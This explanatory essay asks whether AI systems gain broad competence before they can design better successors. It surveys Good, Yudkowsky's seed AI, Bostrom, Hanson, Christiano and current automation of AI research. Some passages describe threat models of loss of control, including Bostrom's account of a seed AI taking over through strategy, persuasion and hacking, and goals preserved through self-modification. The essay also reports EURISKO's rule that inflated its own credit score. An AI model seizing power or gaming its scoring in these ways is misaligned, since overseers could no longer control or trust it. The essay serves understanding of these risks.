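# Whether broad general competence arrives before the ability to design new minds

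## What would it mean for general competence to come first?

People are generally competent. Almost anyone can learn to keep accounts, nurse the sick, farm or argue a case. Yet humans have had roughly the same brain for some 300,000 years, and nobody has designed a mind better than a human one. General competence can therefore exist without the ability to design new minds, and research on artificial intelligence (AI) leaves open which a machine will have first. A program might become able to redesign itself and gain general competence that way. Or it might become competent through training, somewhat as people do through upbringing and schooling, while still being unable to build anything better than itself.

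François Chollet, who wrote the machine-learning library Keras, stated the human case bluntly in a 2017 essay, writing that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than its own (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). He used this to argue that runaway self-improvement by machines is impossible. It is weak evidence for that, because something nobody has done yet may still be possible, as a working aeroplane was in 1900. People also have handicaps that a program would not share. They cannot copy a brain, change one part and run it again, and until recently they had no recipe for making any kind of mind. An AI system would start with the recipe that produced it. The human case therefore shows that competence in most fields does not by itself bring the ability to design a better mind, but we cannot infer from it how wide the gap would be in a machine.

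Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces another of Chollet's points, which holds up better. Human intelligence lies largely outside the brain, in tools and civilization, and that larger system has long been improving itself. The people who reached the Moon had the same kind of brain as hunter-gatherers, so minds can become far more capable without anybody redesigning them.

### The two abilities

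General competence is the ability to do, or quickly learn, most kinds of cognitive work that people do, including unfamiliar work. It comes in degrees and can be uneven across kinds of work. Francois Chollet doubted that "general" means anything here, arguing that a human is specialised in being human just as an octopus is specialised in being an octopus. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that humans can reach the Moon and octopuses can't because the problem humans solve is broader. His response, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

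Yudkowsky used coin flips to make the idea of "more general" exact. In this sense, a method is more general if it can learn to handle a wider range of the situations the world actually presents. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is perfect for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of 1/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads about 2/3. Within a couple of hundred flips it nearly matches the fixed rule on the 0.73 coin, and it also learns every other bias. But on the repeating sequence heads, tails, tails, its probability for heads settles near 1/3, while a person spots the pattern within a dozen flips.

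Some definitions are much more demanding. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, defines artificial general intelligence as a machine that can perform any cognitive task at least as well as any human. On that definition general competence could hardly come first, because AI research is itself a cognitive task. If a machine matched the best researchers and its owners could run thousands of copies, those copies could presumably do what a laboratory does and build a better model than the last one. The mathematician I. J. Good made a similar argument in 1965 for an "intelligence explosion". As Salvaggio (2026) quotes him in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities and counted machine design among them. It makes sense to ask which comes first only if general competence means competence at most kinds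 of work, so that AI research can be an exception.

Successor-building is designing and producing an AI system more capable than the builder. It is unaided when people give no direction.

### How developers make and change current systems

A current AI system is built around a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network rather than writing them by hand. In pretraining, a program runs the network over an enormous amount of text, compares its prediction of each next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights a little after each error. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. Salvaggio credits many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement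 learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

A trained model on its own only turns an input into an output. Engineers surround it with a scaffold (also called a harness) of instructions, tools, memory, and code that determines when to stop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "agent" for the combination, a model that observes and acts in a loop until it reaches a stopping condition. Developers compare models and agents on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for instance, consists of real bug reports from open-source software, and a model succeeds when its change to the code fixes the fault and passes the project's own tests.

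People use "self-improvement" for at least three different changes to such a system. An agent can edit its own scaffold by rewriting its instructions or adding a tool. The scaffold is ordinary text and code, so the agent can read what it is changing. These edits accumulate from one job to the next, but the underlying network does not change. A system can also help change its own weights, for example by producing solutions to problems and then training on the ones that pass a check. This can make it much more capable, but it keeps the architecture and training method that people chose. Designing a new model is a larger undertaking, because someone has to choose an architecture, assemble data, devise the training procedure, run it on thousands of chips and find out whether the result is any better. People edit their own scaffold when they write a checklist and change something like their weights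 when they practise, but nobody has managed to design a new mind.

Getting better at a task is also different from getting better at improving. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) define self-improvement as a change that an agent makes to itself in order to reach its goal better. They call it recursive when later changes use the results of earlier ones, and they reserve "meta-improving" for a gain in the ability to improve oneself. The Go program AlphaGo Zero started from nothing and surpassed the best human players within three days of playing against itself, but it became no better at designing Go programs. By contrast, a model that finds a cheaper way to train models also lowers the cost of looking for the next improvement.

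Any such loop needs a way to tell whether the new version is better, which Chen and colleagues call the evaluator. Evaluation can take a lot of computing time even in a game with clear rules. Turchin and Denkenberger report a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a one per cent gain takes more than 10,000 games between the old and new versions, or about a day on a home computer. The estimate looks optimistic because, if every game ends in a win or a loss, a score of 5,050 to 4,950 is only one standard deviation from an even split.

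### Five steps of successor-building

The work of producing a better model divides into five steps, according to how much of it people still do. The examples for the earlier steps come from *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

1. The system helps human researchers. In the chatbot period, from 2023 to 2025, Anthropic's staff asked for short pieces of code and pasted the output into their own files.
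2. The system does the engineering. A routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where a person would normally have needed two to three days.
3. The system carries out research that people specify. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, with the task of making it run as fast as possible while it still passes the correctness checks. People fix the goal and the measure, and Claude finds the method by rewriting the code, running it and timing it.
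4. The system chooses the research direction. Anthropic's sample question for its most senior staff is "What should the team build next quarter?" The answer depends on judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.
5. The system designs and trains a better successor unaided. Anthropic wrote that its own systems were not there yet, so the example has to be imaginary: a model with the use of a data centre decides what its successor should be, gathers the data, runs the training, tests the outcome and puts it into service, and the successor outperforms it.

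The border between steps 3 and 4 is the hardest to draw. In one of Anthropic's projects, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, so the project belongs at the top of step 3. Chen and colleagues divide direction-setting into verification, which is telling whether a result is good, and deciding what deserves evaluation at all. Better checkers should make verification easier to automate, but they don't help with deciding what to evaluate.

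Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, has divided the work into much smaller tasks. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, lists over sixty tasks in AI research and development. The researchers rate each one from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large chunks under close human direction. At 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. The ratings are the researchers' own judgment, and they admit that the list, which is based on how people work now, would miss an AI system that made progress in a quite different way.

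Development could speed up before step 5 is reached. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, objected that a risk report by Anthropic had overlooked that AI research could accelerate substantially before being fully automated.

### Three orderings

In the redesign-first ordering, a system learns to redesign itself while it is still limited, and becomes generally competent by doing so. Yudkowsky's term "seed AI" describes such a system, an AI built to understand and rewrite its own design. In the competence-first ordering, a system gains broad competence through training before it can build a successor unaided. The online essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues for a version of this view, and says that large research projects contain a lot of work that fits no neat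 category of task. In the research-first ordering, AI systems take over AI research while they are still weak in many other fields. As in the redesign-first ordering, they work on AI before they are broadly competent, but no system has to understand its own design. Trained models could do research as humans do, by running experiments and keeping what works.

Whether a history is research-first or competence-first depends on which step counts as automating AI research and how broad general competence has to be, so a claim about the order needs to specify both. In one possible history, a company's models do nearly all the engineering in its AI development in year 1 (step 2) but are poor at most other professional work. By year 4 they can do, or quickly learn, most kinds of cognitive work. In year 7 one of them designs and trains a better successor with no direction from people (step 5). This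 history is research-first by three years if step 2 counts as automating AI research, but competence-first by three years if only step 5 counts. If general competence means Vinding's "any cognitive task", and the models reach that only in year 9, then the history is research-first even by the step 5 standard.

Companies already disagree in this way about current systems. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article of June 2026, quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in them. Around the same time, Anthropic said that recursive self-improvement had not arrived, using the phrase to mean a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Even one company's figures can be read in several ways. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own research and development. It rated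 more than 90% of the work at "collaborates" or higher, 26% at "leads", and none at full autonomy.

The order affects what people would see before the most capable systems exist, and where they would see it. If general competence comes first, there would be a period in which broadly able systems worked in offices and hospitals while people still directed the design of new ones, and almost anyone could observe the breadth of their abilities. If the ability to design new minds comes first, the public might see very little, because the decisive change would take place inside one project, in a system that still looked unimpressive at most things. The early signs would be in the internal records of AI companies, and an outsider who judged the systems by their legal or medical work could miss them. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes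 public evidence on the automation of AI research as depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

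## Why did early theorists expect danger to begin with self-redesign?

The idea of a decisive change inside one project, in a program still poor at most things, comes mainly from Yudkowsky's writing around 2000. The hope for self-improving software behind it is older. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, traces that hope to the beginnings of computer science and notes that many people saw self-improvement as an easier path to real AI. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that programmers should imitate a child's mind and then educate it. In his scheme, though, people would keep making the changes to the child's design, and most of the adult's competence would come from teaching. Good made the best-known argument that machines would take over the design work, but he didn't put self-redesign first either.

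### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argues in four steps, the last of them partly implicit:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
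4. Those machines could do the same in their turn, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 rests roughly on the idea that people built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better than people at designing machines, so it should be able to design something better than itself. But Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, and no single person is likely to build it. A machine that beats every individual engineer might still fall short of the thousands who produced it. Running many copies of the machine would narrow that gap, though the definition doesn't guarantee that the copies would close it.

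Step 4 needs a further assumption about the size of the gains. Suppose the first successor is better by 10 points on some scale, the next by 5 more, the next by 2.5, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine in this endless series designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the four steps don't rule out a series like this one.

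In this argument, the machine surpasses people at everything before it designs anything, so general competence comes first. Good expected people to build the first such machine, and thought they would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, to do it. Much of his paper is therefore about how groups of neurons might store and recall meanings.

Good's argument would also work for a machine with narrower abilities, because steps 3 and 4 require only the ability to design machines. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could still design a better one, and its successors might also have broader abilities. Good was hopeful about the outcome. He thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but added that it must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

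### A seed that starts below human level

In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky proposed building a seed AI that would be "initially dumber than human" and would redesign itself repeatedly until it passed the human level. He wanted to finish by 2010, preferably by 2005. He set out the design at length in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), and in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) he explained more fully why he thought it could work.

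To understand its own design, such a system must know what each part of its code is for. For example, programmers often use a stack, which stores items and returns the most recently added one first. They can build it from a chain of linked items or from a fixed row of slots. A program that knew what a stack was for would recognise that both versions do the same job, and could swap them when that helped. Yudkowsky noted in 2002 that no existing AI could work this out for itself.

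A seed AI would also have a special aptitude for code. The human visual cortex picks out edges and shapes before people think about them. People have nothing similar for software, so Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has to place one dot at a time. He wanted to give the AI a "codic cortex", a sense for code. *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) insisted that the analogy with vision was exact. The codic cortex would notice small features of a program, then larger ones made up of them, and leave thinking, including turning goals into designs, to the rest of the mind.

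Self-modification would begin early, on small parts of the system with a clear measure of success. One turn of the loop might go as follows, taking memory as the part to improve:

1. The programmers write a crude but complete mind. They give it a way to measure its own memory, such as how quickly it finds a concept and how useful the concept turns out to be.
2. The AI uses its programming skill to write variants of the memory routine, tests them and keeps the best.
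3. Better memory makes all its thinking slightly better, including its programming.
4. The AI goes back to the memory routine, or to some other part, and finds an improvement that it could not have found before.

Yudkowsky qualified step 4 by noting that a second improvement does not have to lead to a third, and that while the AI has rewritten only a few small components, the further effects will be minor compared with the programmers' work. He divided the handover from programmers to AI into four stages. At first the AI does no more than an optimising compiler, which turns a programmer's code into fast machine instructions. Next it improves a few of its own parts, but this hardly speeds up the project. Later it does a significant share of the work, though nearly all the creativity still comes from the programmers. In the last stage the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement,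 but the programmers are still better at it or have more time. He left out the stages where the AI equals or surpasses the programmers, remarking that AI researchers generally treated the subject as taboo.

Yudkowsky thought self-redesign could work even in a system less intelligent than its programmers, and his main example was the compiler. A compiler understands nothing, but programmers leave most low-level optimisation to it because it never gets bored and can take billions of steps a second, while a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second. He thought a slightly intelligent program that was equally tireless could outwork people on larger pieces of design, and that a sense for code might let it beat them at programming well before it matched them at anything else. He also argued that since evolution had produced general intelligence through random variation and selection, without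 any understanding, a modestly intelligent process might do so in much less time.

The compiler is a weaker precedent than it looks. Running an optimising compiler on its own source code produces a faster compiler with exactly the same output as before, and running it again adds nothing. Yudkowsky knew this, and wrote that an AI without significant intelligence would remain at the compiler's stage permanently. Evolution shows that a blind process can produce general intelligence, but it did so through trials on billions of organisms in the real world, and a program editing itself in a laboratory has no such supply of tests.

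Yudkowsky's view in 2002 was therefore less purely redesign-first than the 1999 plan suggests. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was a consequence of seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI". The programmers would first have to build a working mind with some general intelligence, however feeble. *Milestones for GISAI*, a mailing-list post about the project, sets very low first goals. The parts would first have to work in isolation, and then produce one thought together, with every step planned by the programmers. On this view, a little general intelligence comes before redesign, and redesign then produces broad, human-like competence.

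### Why the redesign stage looked dangerous

Yudkowsky called the growth of human knowledge weak self-improvement, because the brain stays the same while the knowledge it works on grows. Strong self-improvement also changes whatever is doing the improving. Eric Baum, who had written a book on machine intelligence, told him in 2006 that he couldn't see a real distinction. Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that Baum should try to make his neurons run at 200 million cycles a second instead of 200 just by thinking. He admitted that this was unfair. An AI can't speed up its chips by thinking either, although its owners can buy more of them. Yudkowsky expected larger gains from changes to the design of the mind, which people can't make to their own minds.

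Yudkowsky's argument that the change would be sudden rests on a threshold. Suppose the programmers make an improvement worth 1 unit, and the AI uses the extra ability to find further improvements worth k units. These lead to others worth k × k, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), which is 2 units when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the sum has no limit and the process no longer needs the programmers. Yudkowsky compared this to a row of dominoes, where the arrangement matters rather than how hard anyone pushes the first one. Yudkowsky (1998) had already concluded on a mailing list that a seed AI would develop in sudden jumps separated by bottlenecks, with slow progress only where people intervened or added computing power.

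He saw no reason for self-improvement to stop at the human level. He argued that people are the first species on Earth able to study the question, so their intelligence is probably the minimum needed for science, not a natural maximum. A self-improving program would stop there only if all its limits happened to fall exactly at the human level.

Self-redesign is dangerous as well as fast because of the goals it could preserve. On his website, Yudkowsky argues that minds able to modify themselves precisely will tend to keep the motives they started with, since a system with a goal has a reason to make sure its later versions share it. The goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself might therefore determine the future of all intelligence descended from Earth. If so, people have to get those goals right before the self-improvement takes off, while the system still looks harmless.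 On the same website, Yudkowsky dismisses everything he wrote up to 2002 as completely obsolete, but he kept his concern with goals.

### Bostrom's formula

For a long time the argument had almost no mathematics. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report that Yudkowsky published in 2013, observes that nobody had formally modelled smarter agents producing still smarter ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, offered a simple framework in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

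rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. Some of the effort comes from people and some from the system. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which most of the improvement comes from the system's own work.

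Suppose people put in 10 units of effort a year and the system puts in a tenth of its intelligence score. The crossover then comes at a score of 100, where the system also contributes 10. The table gives the yearly gain if recalcitrance stays at 1, and if it grows with the score, from 1 at a score of 20 to 15 at a score of 300.

| Intelligence score | Effort from people | Effort from the system | Yearly gain, constant recalcitrance | Yearly gain, rising recalcitrance |
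|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 100 (crossover) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| 300 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 2.7 |

If recalcitrance is constant, the system's growth approaches an exponential curve. If recalcitrance rises, progress slows, even though the system is doing three quarters of the work by the end. Growth doesn't jump in either case at the crossover, where the system starts doing most of the improving, so the crossover does not by itself cause an explosion. Bostrom gave reasons for thinking that recalcitrance might be low near the human level. For example, one missing insight might be holding back a system whose other parts are ready, or a system might be able to absorb a great deal of existing text and hardware quickly. The formula can't be used to estimate how likely these possibilities are. It also treats intelligence as one number, so on its own it can't represent a system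 that is excellent at AI research and poor at everything else.

Bostrom's account of how an AI might take over the world is probably the plainest statement of the view that skill at AI design comes before broad competence. In it, programmers build a seed AI that depends on their help. At some point it becomes better at AI design than they are, and it then uses that one skill to acquire others, such as strategy, persuasion and hacking.

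### Two attempts at self-improving programs

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called a program named EURISKO the best existing example of a seed AI. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed it in the late 1970s and early 1980s. His previous program, AM, explored elementary mathematics with a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for proposing concepts and judging whether they were interesting. It arrived at the idea of prime numbers, among other things. It then became less productive, because rules written for its starting concepts gave poor guidance on the new ones it had invented. To fix this, Lenat stored EURISKO's heuristics in the same form as its concepts, so that a rule for modifying concepts could also modify rules, including itself.

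The best-known result came from a war game. In *EURISKO: A program that learns new heuristics and domain concepts* (1983), Lenat reported that the program had helped him win a national tournament in which players design fleets of spaceships within a fixed budget. EURISKO ran simulated battles, changed the designs and revised its rules for judging changes. Its fleet consisted largely of slow, heavily armoured ships, which the other players had not thought of building. About every twelve hours of machine time, Lenat reviewed the results, threw out rules he thought worthless and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%. EURISKO also produced novel layouts for computer chips.

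EURISKO improved some of its own heuristics, but the improvement did not continue. According to Yudkowsky's later account, the rules for changing rules got somewhat better, made a few more changes to themselves, and then stopped. In terms of the threshold, k was above zero and well below 1. Lenat's paper describes one way the process went wrong. EURISKO scored each rule's worth, and one new rule's score quickly rose almost to the maximum. Lenat found that the rule only added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule had found something valuable. He found this kind of problem hard to prevent in general.

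In 1984, Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown further explained that AM had worked as well as it did because its concepts were short programs in Lisp, a language close to mathematics, so a small random change often produced another meaningful concept. A small change to the code of a heuristic usually produced nonsense. Lenat later decided that programs mainly lacked common knowledge, and spent decades on Cyc, a project to write such knowledge down by hand. Other researchers could do little to check or extend EURISKO because its code was not public. A contributor to *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, a later forum discussion, complained that after half an hour with Lenat's most detailed papers they still couldn't tell even what the program's main loop looked like. Yudkowsky conceded in 2002 that the reported results were controversial and might have been mildly exaggerated. EURISKO is fair evidence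 that a narrow program can improve some of its own methods, but it doesn't provide any evidence that broad competence follows.

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist working in Switzerland, proposed a program that changes itself only when it has a proof that it should. He named it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. *Seed AI*, a wiki entry by prhodes, Dixon-Luinenburg and colleagues, treats it as a rigorous specification of what Yudkowsky had described in words.

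A Gödel machine works on its task while a second process searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its complete program, its goal and what is known about its surroundings. The second process looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program now will bring a higher expected score than keeping the present one, which includes the option of searching for a still better replacement. When the machine finds such a proof, it switches, and the new program may change the proof search itself. If the axioms are correct, the machine never makes a change that lowers its expected score compared with keeping the present program, and it won't accept a small gain if it can prove from the axioms that waiting would be better.

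The machine would almost never change anything, because nobody has axioms for the real world that are accurate enough to prove how well a new program will do in it. Even in a small artificial world, the search for a proof quickly becomes hopeless. With 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ possible strings only 20 symbols long, and a proof about a useful piece of software may run to thousands of lines. A clever search can skip most of the strings, but no known method skips enough of them. Even an unlimited search could miss some real improvements, because Gödel's theorem means they may be impossible to prove from the machine's axioms.

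EURISKO accepted changes on loose evidence, including useless rules, while the Gödel machine requires proof that a change is an improvement and so accepts almost none. Engineers generally take a middle course by running the new version and measuring it, which is practical but can mislead them. Neither EURISKO nor the Gödel machine offers much support for the idea that a system could reach general competence by rewriting itself, because neither had a good way to tell whether a rewrite had made it more intelligent.

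### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted the whole picture. In the exchange that led to Yudkowsky's 1998 reply about snaps and bottlenecks, Hanson argued that people try the large, easy improvements first, so a smarter designer's greater skill goes into harder problems. He added that large, easy improvements are very rare, and that most growth comes from many small ones spread across a whole economy rather than from one creature improving alone. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of easy gains in its own design when nothing else has.

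Yudkowsky replied that he saw long periods of stability with sudden leaps in both evolution and AI research. He also said the comparison was unfair because evolution shaping human brains is one thing improving another, while a seed AI would be improving itself. When asked what his confidence rested on, if not comparable cases, he said in effect that he had designed the system and this was how he thought it would work. That was honest, but it gave Hanson little to examine because the system did not exist.

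Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on a shared blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts ("foom" is slang for a very fast rise in ability). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, keep the results to itself, and emerge when it can take over most industries. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have ever had such a lead in tools for making tools. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed, without having become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights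 as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He proposed "recursivity" as the missing factor, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of its own resources or structure. Engelbart's software helped his engineers write and share documents, but it didn't change the brains that designed the next version. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

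Engelbart's case shows that even a strong head start in tools is not enough when people remain the slowest part of the loop, but it can't settle this question because Yudkowsky was talking about a loop without people. A better test is what Hanson called lumpy design, which he listed among the things that make one competitor pull far ahead of the others. If the quality of a mind depends on a few crucial choices, a small system working on its own code might find them, but if it depends on very many small choices, the system would need something like the experience of a whole industry.

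The objection affects the order of the two abilities as well as the speed. Much of what makes a person competent is knowledge about particular things, such as how contracts fail or what a patient means by "a bit dizzy". A program has to learn such facts from people or from the world, because it can't work them out by rearranging its own code, however well it understands that code. Hanson made this point during the debate when he praised Cyc. He took the lesson of EURISKO to be that researchers overrate architecture and that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. Cyc's method of writing the knowledge by hand did not produce general competence either, but that failure doesn't refute Hanson's point about content. His point counts against any ordering in which a program redesigns itself first and becomes broadly knowledgeable as a result.

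### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, raised a different difficulty in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is great at self-improvement, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. Almost any task is easier to do a little worse, so when many people are trying, the worse version arrives first. A mediocre self-improver would already speed up research somewhat and be worth a lot of money. The great one would then appear in a world that its weaker predecessors had already changed, with competitors not far behind.

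Christiano put the claim in a form that people can check against economic statistics. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the highest rate on record for the world as a whole. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be extremely fast by ordinary standards, and Christiano accepted that AI would eventually improve very quickly.

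The obvious reply to Christiano's argument is that smooth progress can have sudden effects when it crosses a threshold, as when a nuclear reactor goes from just below a self-sustaining reaction to just above it. But by the formula for k, if k rises smoothly from 0 towards 1, it has to pass 0.5, where the programmers' work counts double, and 0.9, where it counts tenfold. The project's own staff would find a tenfold effect on AI research hard to miss. Outsiders might miss it if the project were secret, or if k went from 0.5 to 1 in a few weeks. Christiano's argument makes a visible middle stage likely, but it doesn't show how long that stage lasts.

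Defenders of a sudden jump also point to chimpanzees. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and similar in structure, yet only humans build cities. Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for the ability to accumulate technology, so large improvements in that ability remained available for a long time, until selection happened to favor it. AI developers, by contrast, test for usefulness at every stage and would make such improvements as soon as they could. This answer depends on developers testing for the right qualities. If they measure conversation or coding and miss some other quality that matters for self-improvement, untapped improvements in that quality could accumulate, as they did in the apes.

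Christiano's argument makes it unlikely that a system with no outward sign of unusual ability will rewrite itself into one that nobody can control, which is the scenario that worried Yudkowsky most. But it does not settle whether broad competence or the ability to design new minds comes first, because a mediocre self-improver might be a narrow program that tunes other programs, or a broad one that can also write a contract and plan a hospital's shifts.

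## Why might a learned system be broadly able yet unable to build its successor?

Yudkowsky's seed AI would have been a small program that understood its own design. Companies instead went on to train systems with a fairly simple procedure on a great deal of varied material. These systems gain skills in many fields, but nobody, including the systems themselves, can explain in detail how the skills work. Such a system might be as competent as a good lawyer without being any more able than the lawyer to design a better mind.

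### How simple training produces broad skill

The program that does the training can be very short. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote a teaching version called nanoGPT, with about 300 lines of code each for the network and the training loop. With enough web text and about four days on eight powerful chips, it produces a network of 124 million weights that matches the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Companies use much longer programs for their largest models, partly because thousands of chips have to work together, but the basic loop of predicting, comparing and adjusting is the same.

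The online essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes people in similar terms. A learner starts with some built-in expectations about the world, a reward system and a method of learning, and the essay expects the built-in part to be extremely small beside what the learner ends up knowing. Rough figures bear this out. The human genome has about 3 billion letters worth 2 bits each, or some 750 megabytes, and that has to cover the liver as well as the brain. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion synapses. Even at one bit each they would hold over 10,000 times as much as the genome, so genes cannot specify them one by one. (The essay calls this ordinary learning "continuous recursive self-improvement", which is a much looser use of the phrase than the one in this debate. A child who learns to read has not become better at designing children.)

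Training can produce broad skill rather than an enormous collection of memorised answers because it can favour general methods. In addition, for example, there are 810,000 ways to pair two three-digit numbers, and a network could in principle store every sum. But the method of carrying digits takes up far less room and also works for pairs the network has never seen, so training that keeps rewarding correct sums tends to favour the method. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues more generally that a system can't keep memorising more patterns without starting to understand them at a higher level of abstraction, so there is a continuous spectrum from memorisation to general intelligence. He was disagreeing with Yudkowsky, who had described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a shallow memoriser.

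Ngo argued in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) that developers can train a system directly on a task when they have plenty of examples of it, but they can't have it run a company a million times to practise being a chief executive. He expected AI systems to learn jobs like that indirectly, by training on other tasks with more data and carrying the skills over. People learn accountancy in a similar way, using abilities that evolved for other tasks.

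Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, puts more weight on continual learning. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into a large part that starts life useless and becomes useful by learning, and a small part, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, that supplies drives and rewards. An AI built this way would learn a trade on the job by trying things and noticing what went wrong. Today's language models mostly don't, because their weights stay fixed after training and whatever they learn during a job has to go into notes. A newly trained brain-like system would be a capable generalist, but it would still have to learn AI research as it would any other profession. Byrnes doesn't find this reassuring, because he thinks the core method of learning is simple enough that people would need little further research to get from the first impressive system of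 this kind to one far more capable than they are.

Yudkowsky himself now starts from learned systems. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its main thesis, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. One of the book's premises is that modern AI is "grown" and not "crafted". Prometheus Root's online review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that no one writes the code that produces an AI's behaviour, which comes out of billions of small adjustments that nobody can directly inspect. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to argue that developers can't be sure what a system wants. It also bears on how well a system could modify itself, because it would have no design document to work from.

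### Reading the weights

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues fully worked out how a very small network they had trained did addition modulo 113, in which counting returns to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network used sines and cosines, in effect turning each number into an angle and rotating around a circle. Nobody had programmed that method, and finding it took careful analysis even though the network had only one layer. The largest models have many billions of weights and do much more than addition, so their methods are probably much harder to work out.

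A model with access to its own weights is in the same position as Nanda's team, but with a far bigger network. It can change any number in a very long list, but nothing in the list shows which change would help. Ngo compared this kind of editing to making a person smarter through brain surgery, and thought even a superintelligent system would find it hard.

A learned system's inability to read its own weights is a good reason to doubt that it would improve itself in the way Yudkowsky described around 2000, but not that it could build a successor. The people who build AI systems can't read the weights either, yet they release better models several times a year by changing the training recipe (the architecture, the data, the scoring of attempts or the length of training) and training again. The recipe consists of ordinary code and English, which language models read very well. Claude already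 changes part of it when it speeds up training code at Anthropic. Ngo concluded that "self-improvement" in a neural network would mostly mean changing the training process and training the system, or its replacement, much more. Since anyone can copy a model, he saw little point in asking whether the result was the same system or a new one.

Not understanding the weights makes research more expensive. An engineer who understands a bridge can calculate what a thicker cable will do, but someone who doesn't understand a network has to train the altered version and measure it, which costs a great deal at full scale.

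### Paying for the training run

Training a leading model typically takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. If each training run took three months, at most four generations could be trained each year, however quickly they were designed. Seed AI would not have this limit, because a program that rewrites its own memory routine could test the new version the same afternoon.

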